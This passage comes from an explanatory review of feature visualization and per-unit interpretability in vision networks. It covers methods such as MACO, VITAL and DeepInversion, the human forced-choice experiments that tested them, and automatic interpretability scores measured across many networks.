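People chose correctly well over half the time in the forced-choice tasks, which suggests that trained networks are usually more predictable than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since a viewer's way of reading the images can work for some units and fail for others, and the viewer cannot know in advance which units are which. This answer is consistent with the theorem, but it does not explain why units that people could predict were more common than units that misled them. The scores imply that they were, at least for photographs with extreme activations, because most of the units in those experiments were randomly chosen. The advantage may be small for less extreme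 photographs, since *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found that accuracy with synthesized images fell close to chance for ResNet-50.

Experiments with photographs also show how much researchers miss by studying only a unit's strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the units in ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then calculated how much of each unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

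| Images, starting with the strongest activation | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of blocks | Share of effect, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 images are 0.2% of the collection and account for 1.5% of the effect, so each has nearly eight times the effect of an average image. The difference is larger for late units. Still, someone who understood only those 100 images would know little about what the unit contributes to the network's answers.

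A unit's weaker responses can also be to a different kind of thing than its strongest. Unit 136 in the last group of blocks responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. An accurate picture of its strongest response would show snow but no dogs. Unit 140 is closer to what users of feature visualization hope for, since it responds to birds across its whole range of activations, although the kinds of bird change.

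These two units are chosen examples, but Oikarinen and Weng also measured how well descriptions predict the activations of all the units in that part of ResNet-50. On new photographs, labels from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, which all focus on strong activations, had average correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 with the units' activations. Weighted lists of concepts, fitted to weak as well as strong activations, reached 0.38. Each list can contain up to ten concepts, so some of the improvement probably comes from the lists' length.

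Geirhos and colleagues tested a prediction of their theory on 84 GoogLeNet units. If simple functions are easier to understand from their extremes, people should be better at predicting units whose behavior is closer to linear. For each unit, the researchers started activation maximization from photographs that already activated it strongly and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. A linear unit's gradient would not turn at all. People tended to predict units better when the gradient turned less (a correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and people's scores), but the relationship was strong only for the first few steps. Another measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest that designers might make networks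 easier to interpret by building in more linear behavior.

### Exploration and confirmation

Despite these results, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploratory use, in which an image suggests a hypothesis, such as that a unit detects fur. They do not recommend it for confirmatory use, in which a researcher treats the image as evidence for the hypothesis.

The study of GoogLeNet's curve detectors followed this advice before Geirhos and colleagues gave it. The image of a turtle with goggles remained an unconfirmed suggestion of what a unit in CaffeNet detects.

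Most of the layer-by-layer account of GoogLeNet is also exploratory in this sense. To confirm that module 4b detects parts of objects, for example, someone would have to show that its units respond more strongly to those parts in photographs than to the textures that accompany them.

Geirhos and colleagues also advise researchers to look at photographs alongside the synthesized images and to run the similarity check on every new visualization method. They warn against relying on the synthesized images to inspect a network someone else trained, because its owner can alter it to produce misleading visualizations while barely changing its behavior on photographs.

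## Images for deep ResNets and automatic quality scores, 2019 to 2025

The method that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed on GoogLeNet works poorly on ResNets, where its images tend to be full of fine noise or many copies of one pattern. Researchers proposed several remedies between 2019 and 2025, along with automatic scores to supplement judgments by eye. The newest methods produce images that are much easier to recognize, but they rely more on real photographs, so it is harder to tell which details come from the network.

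Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, attribute the noise to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They made images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories with the GoogLeNet method and found that the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. They suspect that favoring low frequencies, as that method does, stops working in very deep networks. However, they published this measurement only for a vision transformer, a newer, non-convolutional design. They saw no such excess in VGG.

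Fine noise is so effective because many tiny changes add up. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a unit's activation depends on each of the 150,528 numbers in an image with an average absolute weight of 0.1. Changing every number by 0.001 in the favorable direction raises the activation by about 15. Each change is smaller than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so a person would not notice it.

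Repetition has a simpler cause. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last convolutional block over 7 × 7 positions before computing the category scores, so repeating a pattern can raise the average. If a dog's face makes a channel output 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, the average is about 0.2, but with 20 faces it is about 4. GoogLeNet takes a similar average, so this isn't unique to ResNets. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that repetitive patterns are still a problem in newer architectures, and that the images become harder to interpret as networks get larger.

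### Training a network to ignore small changes

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, first showed that ordinary ResNet-50s respond to changes people can't see. They altered a photograph so that it still looked like the original to a person, but the outputs of the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those for a completely different photograph.

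They then trained ResNet-50s to resist such changes. The training looks for the weights that solve

min E [ max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *L* is the network's loss on photograph *x* with label *y*, E is the average over the training photographs, and δ is a change of length at most ε. For each photograph, the computer finds the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The output of a network trained this way can't depend heavily on thousands of tiny changes like those in the example.

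Engstrom and colleagues maximized the activation of units in the last hidden layer without a regularizer. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the resulting images often resembled the starting image or showed abstract patterns. For the robust ResNet-50, the images showed recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs. A given unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the photographs that activated the unit most. Engstrom and colleagues judged by eye that these images were much clearer than regularized images for an ordinary VGG-16. Their main results use nine broad groups of ImageNet categories, such as dogs and insects, but the images for a network trained on all of ImageNet were similar.

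Their approach moves the constraint from the search into training, so no regularizer can add its own details to the images. But it produces a different network, so a clear picture of a unit in a robust ResNet-50 is not evidence about the units of an ordinary one. Later researchers measured how well people predict the units of a robust ResNet-50. The images also show stripes, which are a texture, and limbs, which are a part, in a layer where the hierarchy predicts whole objects.

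### Matching the network's stored averages

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, kept the ordinary network and changed the search. They wanted to train new networks without access to the original photographs, so they developed DeepInversion, which synthesizes images for a category output. It relies on batch normalization layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel's outputs over the training photographs. The search adds the penalty

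*R*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖μ<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) − *m*<sub>*l*</sub>‖ + Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖σ²<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) − *v*<sub>*l*</sub>‖

where μ<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) and σ²<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) are the means and variances of the channels in layer *l* for a batch of synthesized images, and *m*<sub>*l*</sub> and *v*<sub>*l*</sub> are the stored values. Yin and colleagues also kept the older penalties on total variation and pixel values.

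Suppose a layer has one channel with a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 2. An image full of copies of one pattern might make the channel output 10 everywhere, giving a mean of 10 and a variance of 0. The penalty is then 8 + 2 = 10, which the search can reduce by removing copies.

Unlike a learned image prior, this penalty needs no second network. But the stored values describe photographs of all categories together, so the penalty pushes every image toward typical photographs, whether or not the chosen output requires it. The method also requires batch normalization, which the original AlexNet and VGG-16 lack.

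The images for ResNet-50 show detailed objects in suitable surroundings, such as a catamaran on water. The stored values are the same for every category, so the water probably comes from the catamaran score, and this output would then respond partly to water. However, colors and backgrounds were often similar across images. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may keep only a simplified background, such as green for grass, or that starting every search from the same kind of noise may have reduced the variety. They also found that the style changed with the settings used to generate the images.

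A new ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 140,000 of these images, with the original network's outputs as labels, reached a top-1 accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 77.3% for the original. This doesn't show that the images depict the categories accurately, because images can evidently be used to train a network well without being made for ImageNet's categories. In a shorter training run, photographs from another collection, MS COCO, gave 72.3%, while the synthesized images gave 68.0%.

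### Fixing the strength of each wave

Fel and colleagues returned to the waves used in the GoogLeNet method. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Their method, MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization), sets each magnitude to its average in ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

φ\* = argmax *a*(*F*⁻¹(*re*<sup>*i*φ</sup>))

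Here *r* stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ stands for the phases, and *F*⁻¹ adds up the waves to make an image.

Changing only the phase of its waves can change a picture considerably. For example, sin(*t*) + sin(3*t*)/3 has a broad, fairly flat top, with values of 0.94, 0.67 and 0.94 at 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Shifting the second wave by half a cycle, without changing its strength, gives sin(*t*) − sin(3*t*)/3, which has a sharp peak, with values of 0.47, 1.33 and 0.47. MACO can therefore draw different shapes, but it can't add noise by strengthening the fine waves. Fel and colleagues cite experiments on human vision in which people recognized objects mainly by phase.

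At each step, the computer also adds random noise and enlarges a random crop covering about a quarter of the image. These two transformations replace the ten used in the GoogLeNet method by Fel and colleagues, who can also apply a transparency mask to hide areas that had little influence on the search.

Fixing the magnitude can also hide regular patterns. A chain-link fence, for example, concentrates its energy in a few waves, and MACO can't reproduce that concentration. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the wave strengths of natural photographs. The constraint also allows an image to contain several copies of the same feature, and cropping may encourage this, because a crop that misses the only copy won't activate the unit.

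### Matching photographs of the target

VITAL drops the goal of maximizing activation. Instead, it makes an image whose activations in several layers have nearly the same distribution as those of real photographs:

1. Choose 50 reference images. For a category, these are random training photographs of it. For a channel, they are the patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
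2. Run them through the network. For every channel in the chosen layers, sort the outputs at all positions from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists over the references.
3. Sort the outputs for the synthesized image in the same way.
4. Change the image to reduce the squared differences between values of equal rank.

This is stricter than matching means and variances. Suppose a channel has three positions. The references have one strong response, with values of 1, 1 and 4, and an image has two weaker ones, with values of 0, 3 and 3. Both lists have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so DeepInversion's penalty would be zero. VITAL's differences are 1, 2 and 1, with a mean square of 2.

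Sorting discards the positions of the responses. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL, like the other methods, has difficulty with complex arrangements, such as an ambulance. When they matched only ResNet-50's early layers, the images showed mainly colors and textures, while later layers added shapes and structure. This apparent feature hierarchy is partly a product of the method, because early units have small receptive fields, and little more than color and texture can remain once the positions of their responses are gone.

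For channels inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target channel. It estimates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target channel and divides that channel's activation among earlier units. If an ear detector's reference images also show grass, a grass channel might have an activation of 8 and a relevance of 0, while an ear channel has an activation of 5 and a relevance of 0.6. The search then tries to match the products, 0 and 3, so it gains little by drawing grass.

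Görgün and colleagues used this version to visualize the three channels in ResNet-50's last hidden layer most relevant to each of three categories. They interpreted the zebra channels as stripes and fur texture, those for a dog breed as legs, ears and fur of a certain color, and those for pineapple as groups of fruit. If these labels are right, textures and parts remain important just before the category scores. But Görgün and colleagues chose the categories and labels themselves.

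They also clustered the references for polysemantic channels and made one image per cluster. For channel 485, this gave separate images of a burrito and a dog's body, whereas MACO had produced a single image. The two meanings came from the clusters of photographs, so clustering natural exemplars could have revealed them without synthesis.

### What the automatic scores measure

Fel et al. and Görgün et al. used several scores to compare methods. All the scores in the table apply to images made for category outputs.

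| Score | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target-class accuracy | How often the visualized network gives the image the intended label | Whether a person could recognize the image |
| Transfer accuracy | How often other classifiers give it that label | Features peculiar to the visualized network |
| Nearest-neighbor plausibility | Distance in a network's middle layers from photographs of the category (lower is better) | Whether the image adds anything to a photograph |
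| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | Difference between the feature statistics of synthesized images and photographs (lower is better) | The quality of any single image |
| CLIP zero-shot recognition | How often CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, matches the image to the category's name | Whether the visualized network uses what CLIP recognizes |

Yin and colleagues' results show that target-class accuracy guarantees little. ResNet-50 correctly classified all the images from both DeepInversion and a simpler search with only the two older penalties. Four other classifiers correctly classified 80.1% to 94.4% of the DeepInversion images, but only 6.7% to 28.0% of the others. This transfer accuracy is a better test of recognizability, but classifiers trained on the same photographs can rely on the same shortcuts. An image that accurately shows something peculiar to one network would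 also score badly.

Yin and colleagues also report the Inception Score, which is high if a classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many categories. DeepInversion scored 60.6 and the simpler search scored 6.2. The score doesn't penalize images that a network classifies confidently but people can't recognize, like the bell pepper described earlier.

FID describes two sets of images by the means and covariances of their features in a chosen network. With only one feature, it would be

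FID = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

where *m* is the mean and *s* the standard deviation in each set. If photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a set of identical images with a value of 5 gets an FID of 4, even though each image is perfectly average. A method that produces one good, typical image per category can therefore lose points for lack of variety.

The scale of FID scores also depends on which network supplies the features. For the GoogLeNet method's images for DenseNet-121, Görgün and colleagues report an FID of 409.9 with ResNet-50's features and 1.6 with DenseNet-121's own. FID is therefore only useful for comparing methods on one architecture with the same features.

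Görgün and colleagues turned each category name into 80 phrases, such as "a photo of a" followed by the name, and averaged CLIP's numerical codes for them. CLIP then assigned the image to the category whose average was closest to the image's own code. This is the strongest automatic test of recognizability because CLIP is independent of the visualized network. But CLIP might match an image to a category by its texture or background instead of by an object.

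### ResNet-50 and ResNetV2

Görgün and colleagues tested the methods on PyTorch's ResNet-50. "Fourier" is their version of the GoogLeNet method. The first row gives CLIP's results for ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly.

| Images | Target-class accuracy | FID | CLIP top-1 | CLIP top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% | 92.2% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% | 18.3% |
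| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% | 92.6% |

CLIP recognized VITAL's images nearly as often as photographs, and more than twice as often as DeepInversion's. DeepInversion had the better FID, so the two scores rank the methods differently on realism. DeepInversion has an advantage on FID because its penalty adjusts the means and variances of ResNet-50's channels, and FID compares similar statistics in the same network.

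DeepInversion's results also depend heavily on how many images it makes at once. The table's results are for batches of 64. With one image at a time, FID rose to 123.8 and CLIP's top-1 accuracy fell to 4.7%, while target-class accuracy stayed at 100%. A single image has to match the averages of the whole training set, which few real photographs would do.

Fourier and MACO have low target-class accuracy even though both methods try to raise the category's score, because raising one score doesn't keep the others down. For example, ResNet-50 classified MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. Görgün and colleagues also made MACO images 1,024 pixels wide instead of 224. They found the larger images easier to read, but target-class accuracy fell to 2.1% and CLIP's top-1 accuracy to 1.6%.

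Fel and colleagues' own results look much better for MACO. They tested images for ResNetV2, the later version of ResNet.

| Score for ResNetV2 images | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor plausibility | 1,248 | 1,837 |
| FID | 312.7 | 318.2 |
| Transfer to MobileNet | 93% | 36% |
| Transfer to VGG-16 | 90% | 20% |
| Transfer to Xception | 97% | 64% |
| Transfer to EfficientNet | 82% | 21% |
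| Transfer to ConvNeXt | 93% | 60% |
| Transfer to DenseNet | 93% | 25% |

Both studies rank MACO above Fourier, but they disagree about how recognizable MACO's images are. Six other classifiers recognized most of them in one study, while in the other even the visualized network recognized fewer than a third. Comparing the studies' FIDs can't resolve this disagreement, because Fel and colleagues used features from Inception v3 and Görgün and colleagues used features from ResNet-50.

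The studies also used different networks and weights. Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide for 500 categories, while Görgün and colleagues' scores come from smaller images for all 1,000. Fel and colleagues' Fourier baseline used ten transformations, and Görgün and colleagues' used only MACO's two. CLIP may also be a stricter test than classifiers trained on the same 1,000 categories, but that can't explain why ResNet-50 recognized so few images made to raise its own scores.

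Results for hidden channels suggest that the images may have been poorly optimized in the VITAL comparison. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesized images for 90 units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On average, a MACO image activated its unit more strongly than a given photograph in only 26% of comparisons, compared with 31% for Fourier and 56% for VITAL. In GoogLeNet, however, synthesized images usually activated units far more strongly than natural exemplars did. Images may be much harder to optimize for ResNet-50, or the settings may not have suited it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well activation maximization could work on ResNet-50 with better settings.

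### How much of the image comes from photographs

VITAL's category images score well partly because VITAL copies the activation statistics of real photographs of a category, and FID measures how close images are to such photographs. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. For the same reason, VITAL would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check.

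VITAL's target-class accuracy follows almost directly from its method. ResNet-50 calculates category scores from the average output of each channel in its last block. VITAL matches the sorted outputs of those channels to outputs from 50 reference photographs, which also matches their averages. An image that matches closely therefore gets nearly the average of the photographs' scores, which will usually favor the right category.

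VITAL's loss for category images does not include the category's score. Suppose someone retrained only the final layer of ResNet-50 so that the "cow" output responded only to grass. VITAL would make the same image for the original and retrained networks, because it would use the same cow photographs and the same earlier layers. The image might be an excellent picture of a cow even though the retrained output no longer responded to cows. This matters for the hierarchy because a whole cow in the image isn't evidence that the output needs a whole cow.

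Adding relevance to category images makes them reflect the network's decision. When Görgün and colleagues added it to the image for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image focused on the cap and the color of its spores, while the version without relevance showed more of the mushroom. They describe a trade-off between images that people find easy to interpret and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning. Their main comparison uses the version without relevance.

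They also changed the reference photographs while keeping the network the same. After they contaminated the references with 20 photographs from other categories, CLIP's top-1 accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while target-class accuracy stayed at 99.9%. With only five references instead of 50, FID improved to 40.3 but CLIP's accuracy fell to 57.6%. The photographs clearly influence the image strongly, but the method worked nearly as well with photographs that the network had not trained on, so it is not simply copying the training set.

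MACO uses much less information from photographs, only the average strength of each wave. Even so, Fel and colleagues found a conflict between realism and activation when they removed parts of the method one after another and measured the results on FlexiViT, a vision transformer.

| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.1 |
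| Without transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.1 |
| Also without cropping | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |

Removing the two transformations more than doubled the category score but made the images less plausible. The most natural image is therefore not the one that activates the output most. It may leave out something the output responds to, although that could be fine noise that never occurs in photographs. The two measures don't always conflict, since full MACO did better on both than the GoogLeNet method with its transformations (3.2 and 673.3).

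These distances have no fixed scale, so scores can be compared only within one table, even for the same method and network. For example, MACO's plausibility on FlexiViT is 1,473 instead of 571.7 in the main comparison by Fel and colleagues.

### Tests with people

Fel and colleagues also tested their images in a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion task. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each person saw images from one of three methods (MACO with the transparency mask, MACO without it, or the GoogLeNet method) or saw no images. Everyone judged 19 category outputs, such as "peacock" and "hot dog", in each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

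In a 42-person pilot, participants who saw no visualizations chose correctly 83% of the time, often because the square in one of the two query images covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

They analyzed the answers as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Compared with no images, MACO multiplied the odds by about 2.5 without the mask and by about 2 with it. For example, multiplying the odds by 2.5 would take someone from 60% right answers to about 79%. Both versions of MACO did significantly better than the GoogLeNet method, which did not differ significantly from no images. The mask made no significant difference.

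This is better evidence of usefulness than any automatic score, but the study had no group with natural exemplars, so it can't show whether MACO helps more than photographs. It also tested only category outputs. In many trials, participants could have decided which object should stay visible just by recognizing the category from the image, so we can infer little from the results about channels in the middle of a network.

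The study also does not establish separately that MACO helps with ResNet-50. The analysis assumed that each method had the same effect on the odds for all three networks, and a model without this assumption fitted almost equally well. Participants found the vision transformer hardest to predict. They did no worse with ResNet-50 than with VGG-16, so greater depth did not make these outputs harder to predict.

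Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to rate how well images matched a category name, rate how well images for hidden channels matched photographs that activate those channels, and describe images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task heavily favors VITAL because it makes its images from the patches that most activate a channel, and participants compared the images with patches of that kind.

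The third part is more convincing because participants didn't know the category. A language program scored how close their descriptions were to the correct name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than DeepInversion's or MACO's. People can therefore tell what VITAL's images show. Earlier researchers had often claimed this about their own images without testing it. The result doesn't establish that the network relies on the same features people used to identify the images.

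In a further study, 42 people did an occlusion task based on the two earlier ones, with ResNet-50 only. For four category outputs, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with Fourier. For nine hidden channels, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier. If each person answered three questions per method about the hidden channels, as the design suggests, VITAL led MACO by eight answers out of 126. Görgün and colleagues report no scores for people without visualizations. Given the 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot, participants might have answered many of these questions correctly without them.

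## Comparing the interpretability of architectures, 2023 to 2026

The forced-choice experiments of 2020 and 2021 used only units from GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel repeated the original task with nine networks to test whether larger and more accurate networks have units that are easier to understand. None of the nine did better than GoogLeNet. Network Dissection had ranked GoogLeNet below ResNet-152 and VGG-16, but by counting matches with labeled concepts rather than testing people's predictions.

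### Nine networks

| Network | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | The smallest network, and the one in the earlier experiments |
| ResNet-50 | The standard version, for comparison with its variants |
| WideResNet-50 | Wider layers |
| DenseNet-201 | More layers |
| ConvNeXt-B | A newer convolutional design, and the largest network (89 million parameters) |
| ViT-B/32 | A vision transformer |
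| CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B/32 | Trained first on 400 million captioned images |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Trained to resist small changes to the image |

AlexNet and VGG are missing, so the study covers only two of the four main architectures.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel sampled 84 units from each network by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Sampling from all units at once would have favored late layers, which usually have more channels. In most networks, they sampled from convolutional layers, normalization layers and the points where a shortcut joins the main path. In GoogLeNet, they sampled only from the last layers of each Inception module, so its results are not quite comparable with those of the other networks.

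The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each judged 40 units, and 30 people judged each unit. The researchers collected 133,310 responses, of which about 76,000 passed checks on attention, speed and repeat participation. They published all the responses as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), which covers 767 units.

Making comparable synthesized images for so many networks was difficult. Researchers had tuned the method from *Feature Visualization* on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer. They therefore chose the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit:

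1. Record the strongest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces.
2. Synthesize images without the diversity term, and check that they exceed this activation.
3. Add the diversity term with a weight of 1, then 10, then 100 and so on, until the images no longer activate the unit as strongly as the best photograph.
4. Search between the last weight that worked and the first that failed, halving the interval six times, and keep the largest weight that works.

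Each search ran for at least 2,500 steps and until the gradient stopped shrinking. The final images always activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. Poor optimization therefore can't explain weak results here, although it could explain the weak ResNet-50 images in the VITAL comparison.

However, this procedure may not produce the most helpful images, because a larger weight makes the diversity term more likely to add unrelated details.

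### Natural exemplars and synthesized images

With natural exemplars, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. Participants did worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the size they considered practically relevant, so smaller differences could easily have been missed.

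Scores were lower with synthesized images in all seven networks for which the researchers made them. The researchers left out the two transformers because the existing method for transformers added so much noise that it amounted to a random search, and without the noise it produced unintelligible images.

The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores with synthesized images, but accuracy made no difference to scores with natural exemplars. If the units were harder to understand in more accurate networks, scores with natural exemplars should have fallen too. The decline may therefore be due more to the synthesis method, which was developed on GoogLeNet, than to the units.

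The results for the robust ResNet-50 support this interpretation. Participants did significantly better with its synthesized images than with those for the standard ResNet-50, and better than with those for every other network except GoogLeNet. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that robust training gives clearer images, and here the images were also more useful. But natural exemplars were far more helpful, even for the robust network.

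### Depth and difficulty

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested whether people find early or late layers easier to interpret. Using only natural exemplars, they averaged the scores of the sampled units in each layer and correlated these averages with the layer's position in the network. They found no substantial correlation in most of the networks.

The two CLIP networks were exceptions, with strong correlations in which later layers were easier to interpret than early ones. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet had much smaller correlations, so the cause must lie in the training. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest it is the size of the dataset. But the CLIP networks also learned to match images with captions instead of sorting them into 1,000 categories, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

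The flat results for most networks, like the similar scores across GoogLeNet's modules, neither confirm nor refute the feature hierarchy. A network that detects edges, then textures, then objects might score 85% in every layer if people recognize all three equally well, but a network with only texture detectors might also score 85% in every layer.

The rising scores in the CLIP networks are just as ambiguous. Later units might detect whole objects, which are easy to recognize, or early units might have become more polysemantic, which would lower their scores without any change in the later ones. Testing the hierarchy would require recording what participants thought each unit detected and checking whether they were right.

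### Less extreme photographs

The main experiment again used extreme query images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested less extreme ones on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. They took the high-activation image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations and chose a correspondingly less extreme low-activation image. The reference images stayed the same.

An activation at the 99th percentile is still strong, since only about 13,000 of the roughly 1.3 million training images activate the unit more. Yet accuracy with natural exemplars dropped sharply at this level and continued to fall at the harder ones. Accuracy with synthesized images fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers did not test them further.

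Units that were easy with extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones. A high score in the main experiment therefore shows that people can recognize a unit's strongest responses, but not that they understand the unit in general.

Expecting people to generalize from a unit's strongest activations might be unfair if the unit responds to something else at lower levels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that activations taper off smoothly, without separate peaks that would suggest separate kinds of behavior. But they show distributions for 15 units in GoogLeNet, not for the two networks in the harder test. A smooth distribution can also hide a change in content. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs. Its activations could also taper off smoothly, and an image of snow would not help anyone predict its response to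 photographs of dogs.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a program that does the task in place of people. It uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers had fitted to people's judgments.

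For a query image *q* and a set of reference images *E*, let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between *q* and the images in *E*. The program first calculates how much more the query image resembles the high-activation references *E*⁺ than the low-activation references *E*⁻:

Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

It does this for the correct query image *q*⁺ and the wrong one *q*⁻, and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

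*p* = σ( [Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)] / *τ* )

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which is 0.5 when *z* is 0 and approaches 1 as *z* grows. The constant *τ* sets the program's confidence. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

For example, suppose the correct answer is a photograph of a heron, with a similarity of 0.50 to the high-activation references and 0.20 to the low-activation ones. The wrong answer is a truck, with similarities of 0.25 and 0.35. Then Δ is 0.30 for the heron and −0.10 for the truck, a difference of 0.40. With *τ* = 0.16, the probability of a correct choice is σ(2.5), or 92%. (The published formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. With similarities between −1 and 1, no score could then exceed 0.66, but some units score 0.99, so division is presumably what the researchers intended.)

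The constant is the only number they fitted to the human data, using 5% of the units in IMI. They then checked the score in several ways:

- The average scores for whole networks had a correlation of 0.98 with people's averages. This covers 14 experimental settings, because two of the networks appear more than once. If the extra settings are the harder versions of the task, they would have spread out the scores and made a high correlation easier to get.
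- For single units, the correlation was 0.80. With only about 30 answers per unit, chance variation in those answers would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82.
- The program picked the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 people, the easiest units scored significantly higher than randomly chosen ones, and the hardest scored significantly lower.
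- With synthesized images as references, the correlation for whole networks was 0.95.

The third check is the most convincing, because the predictions came before the human answers.

The program uses only the images on the screen and measures their overall resemblance, without identifying which feature they share. Yet it reproduces people's scores about as well as the data allow. This fits the earlier suspicion that participants match query images to similar-looking references without necessarily identifying what the unit detects. The choice of similarity measure matters, however, as older measures based on AlexNet and VGG-16 had correlations of only 0.50 and 0.70 with the scores of single units.

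### Results for 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using natural exemplars as references. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine-model study had found no such relationship for natural exemplars, but nine networks are too few to reliably detect a correlation of this strength.

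The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network. Most of the differences between networks came from the worst units. Some networks had a separate group of units that the program could hardly predict, with scores only slightly above 0.5. A network's average score can therefore make all its units look difficult when most are as easy as GoogLeNet's.

A unit might score low because it responds to several unrelated things or because it responds to one thing that is hard to recognize, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does, using one measure of how clear the common theme of a unit's images is and another of whether the images have several distinct themes.

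Convolutional layers also scored slightly higher than batch normalization layers. The nine-model study's sample from ResNet-50 included normalization layers, while its sample from GoogLeNet came from the ends of the modules. Some of GoogLeNet's advantage in that study could therefore have come from the choice of layers.

Wider layers also tended to score higher. The superposition hypothesis would predict this, because a layer with more units has less need to store several features in each unit. But width often increases with depth, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not separate their effects.

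They found a clearer pattern with depth than the nine-model study had. Scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily through most of the rest and dropped again in the last tenth. The final drop is consistent with the confusing images from GoogLeNet's last module. The pattern is an average over hundreds of networks, which smooths out large differences between individual units. It can therefore be real but hard to detect in a sample of 84 units from one network.

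It would be tempting to read the long rise as evidence for the hierarchy, on the assumption that late units score well because they detect objects. An experiment on training suggests caution. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and calculated the score after each one:

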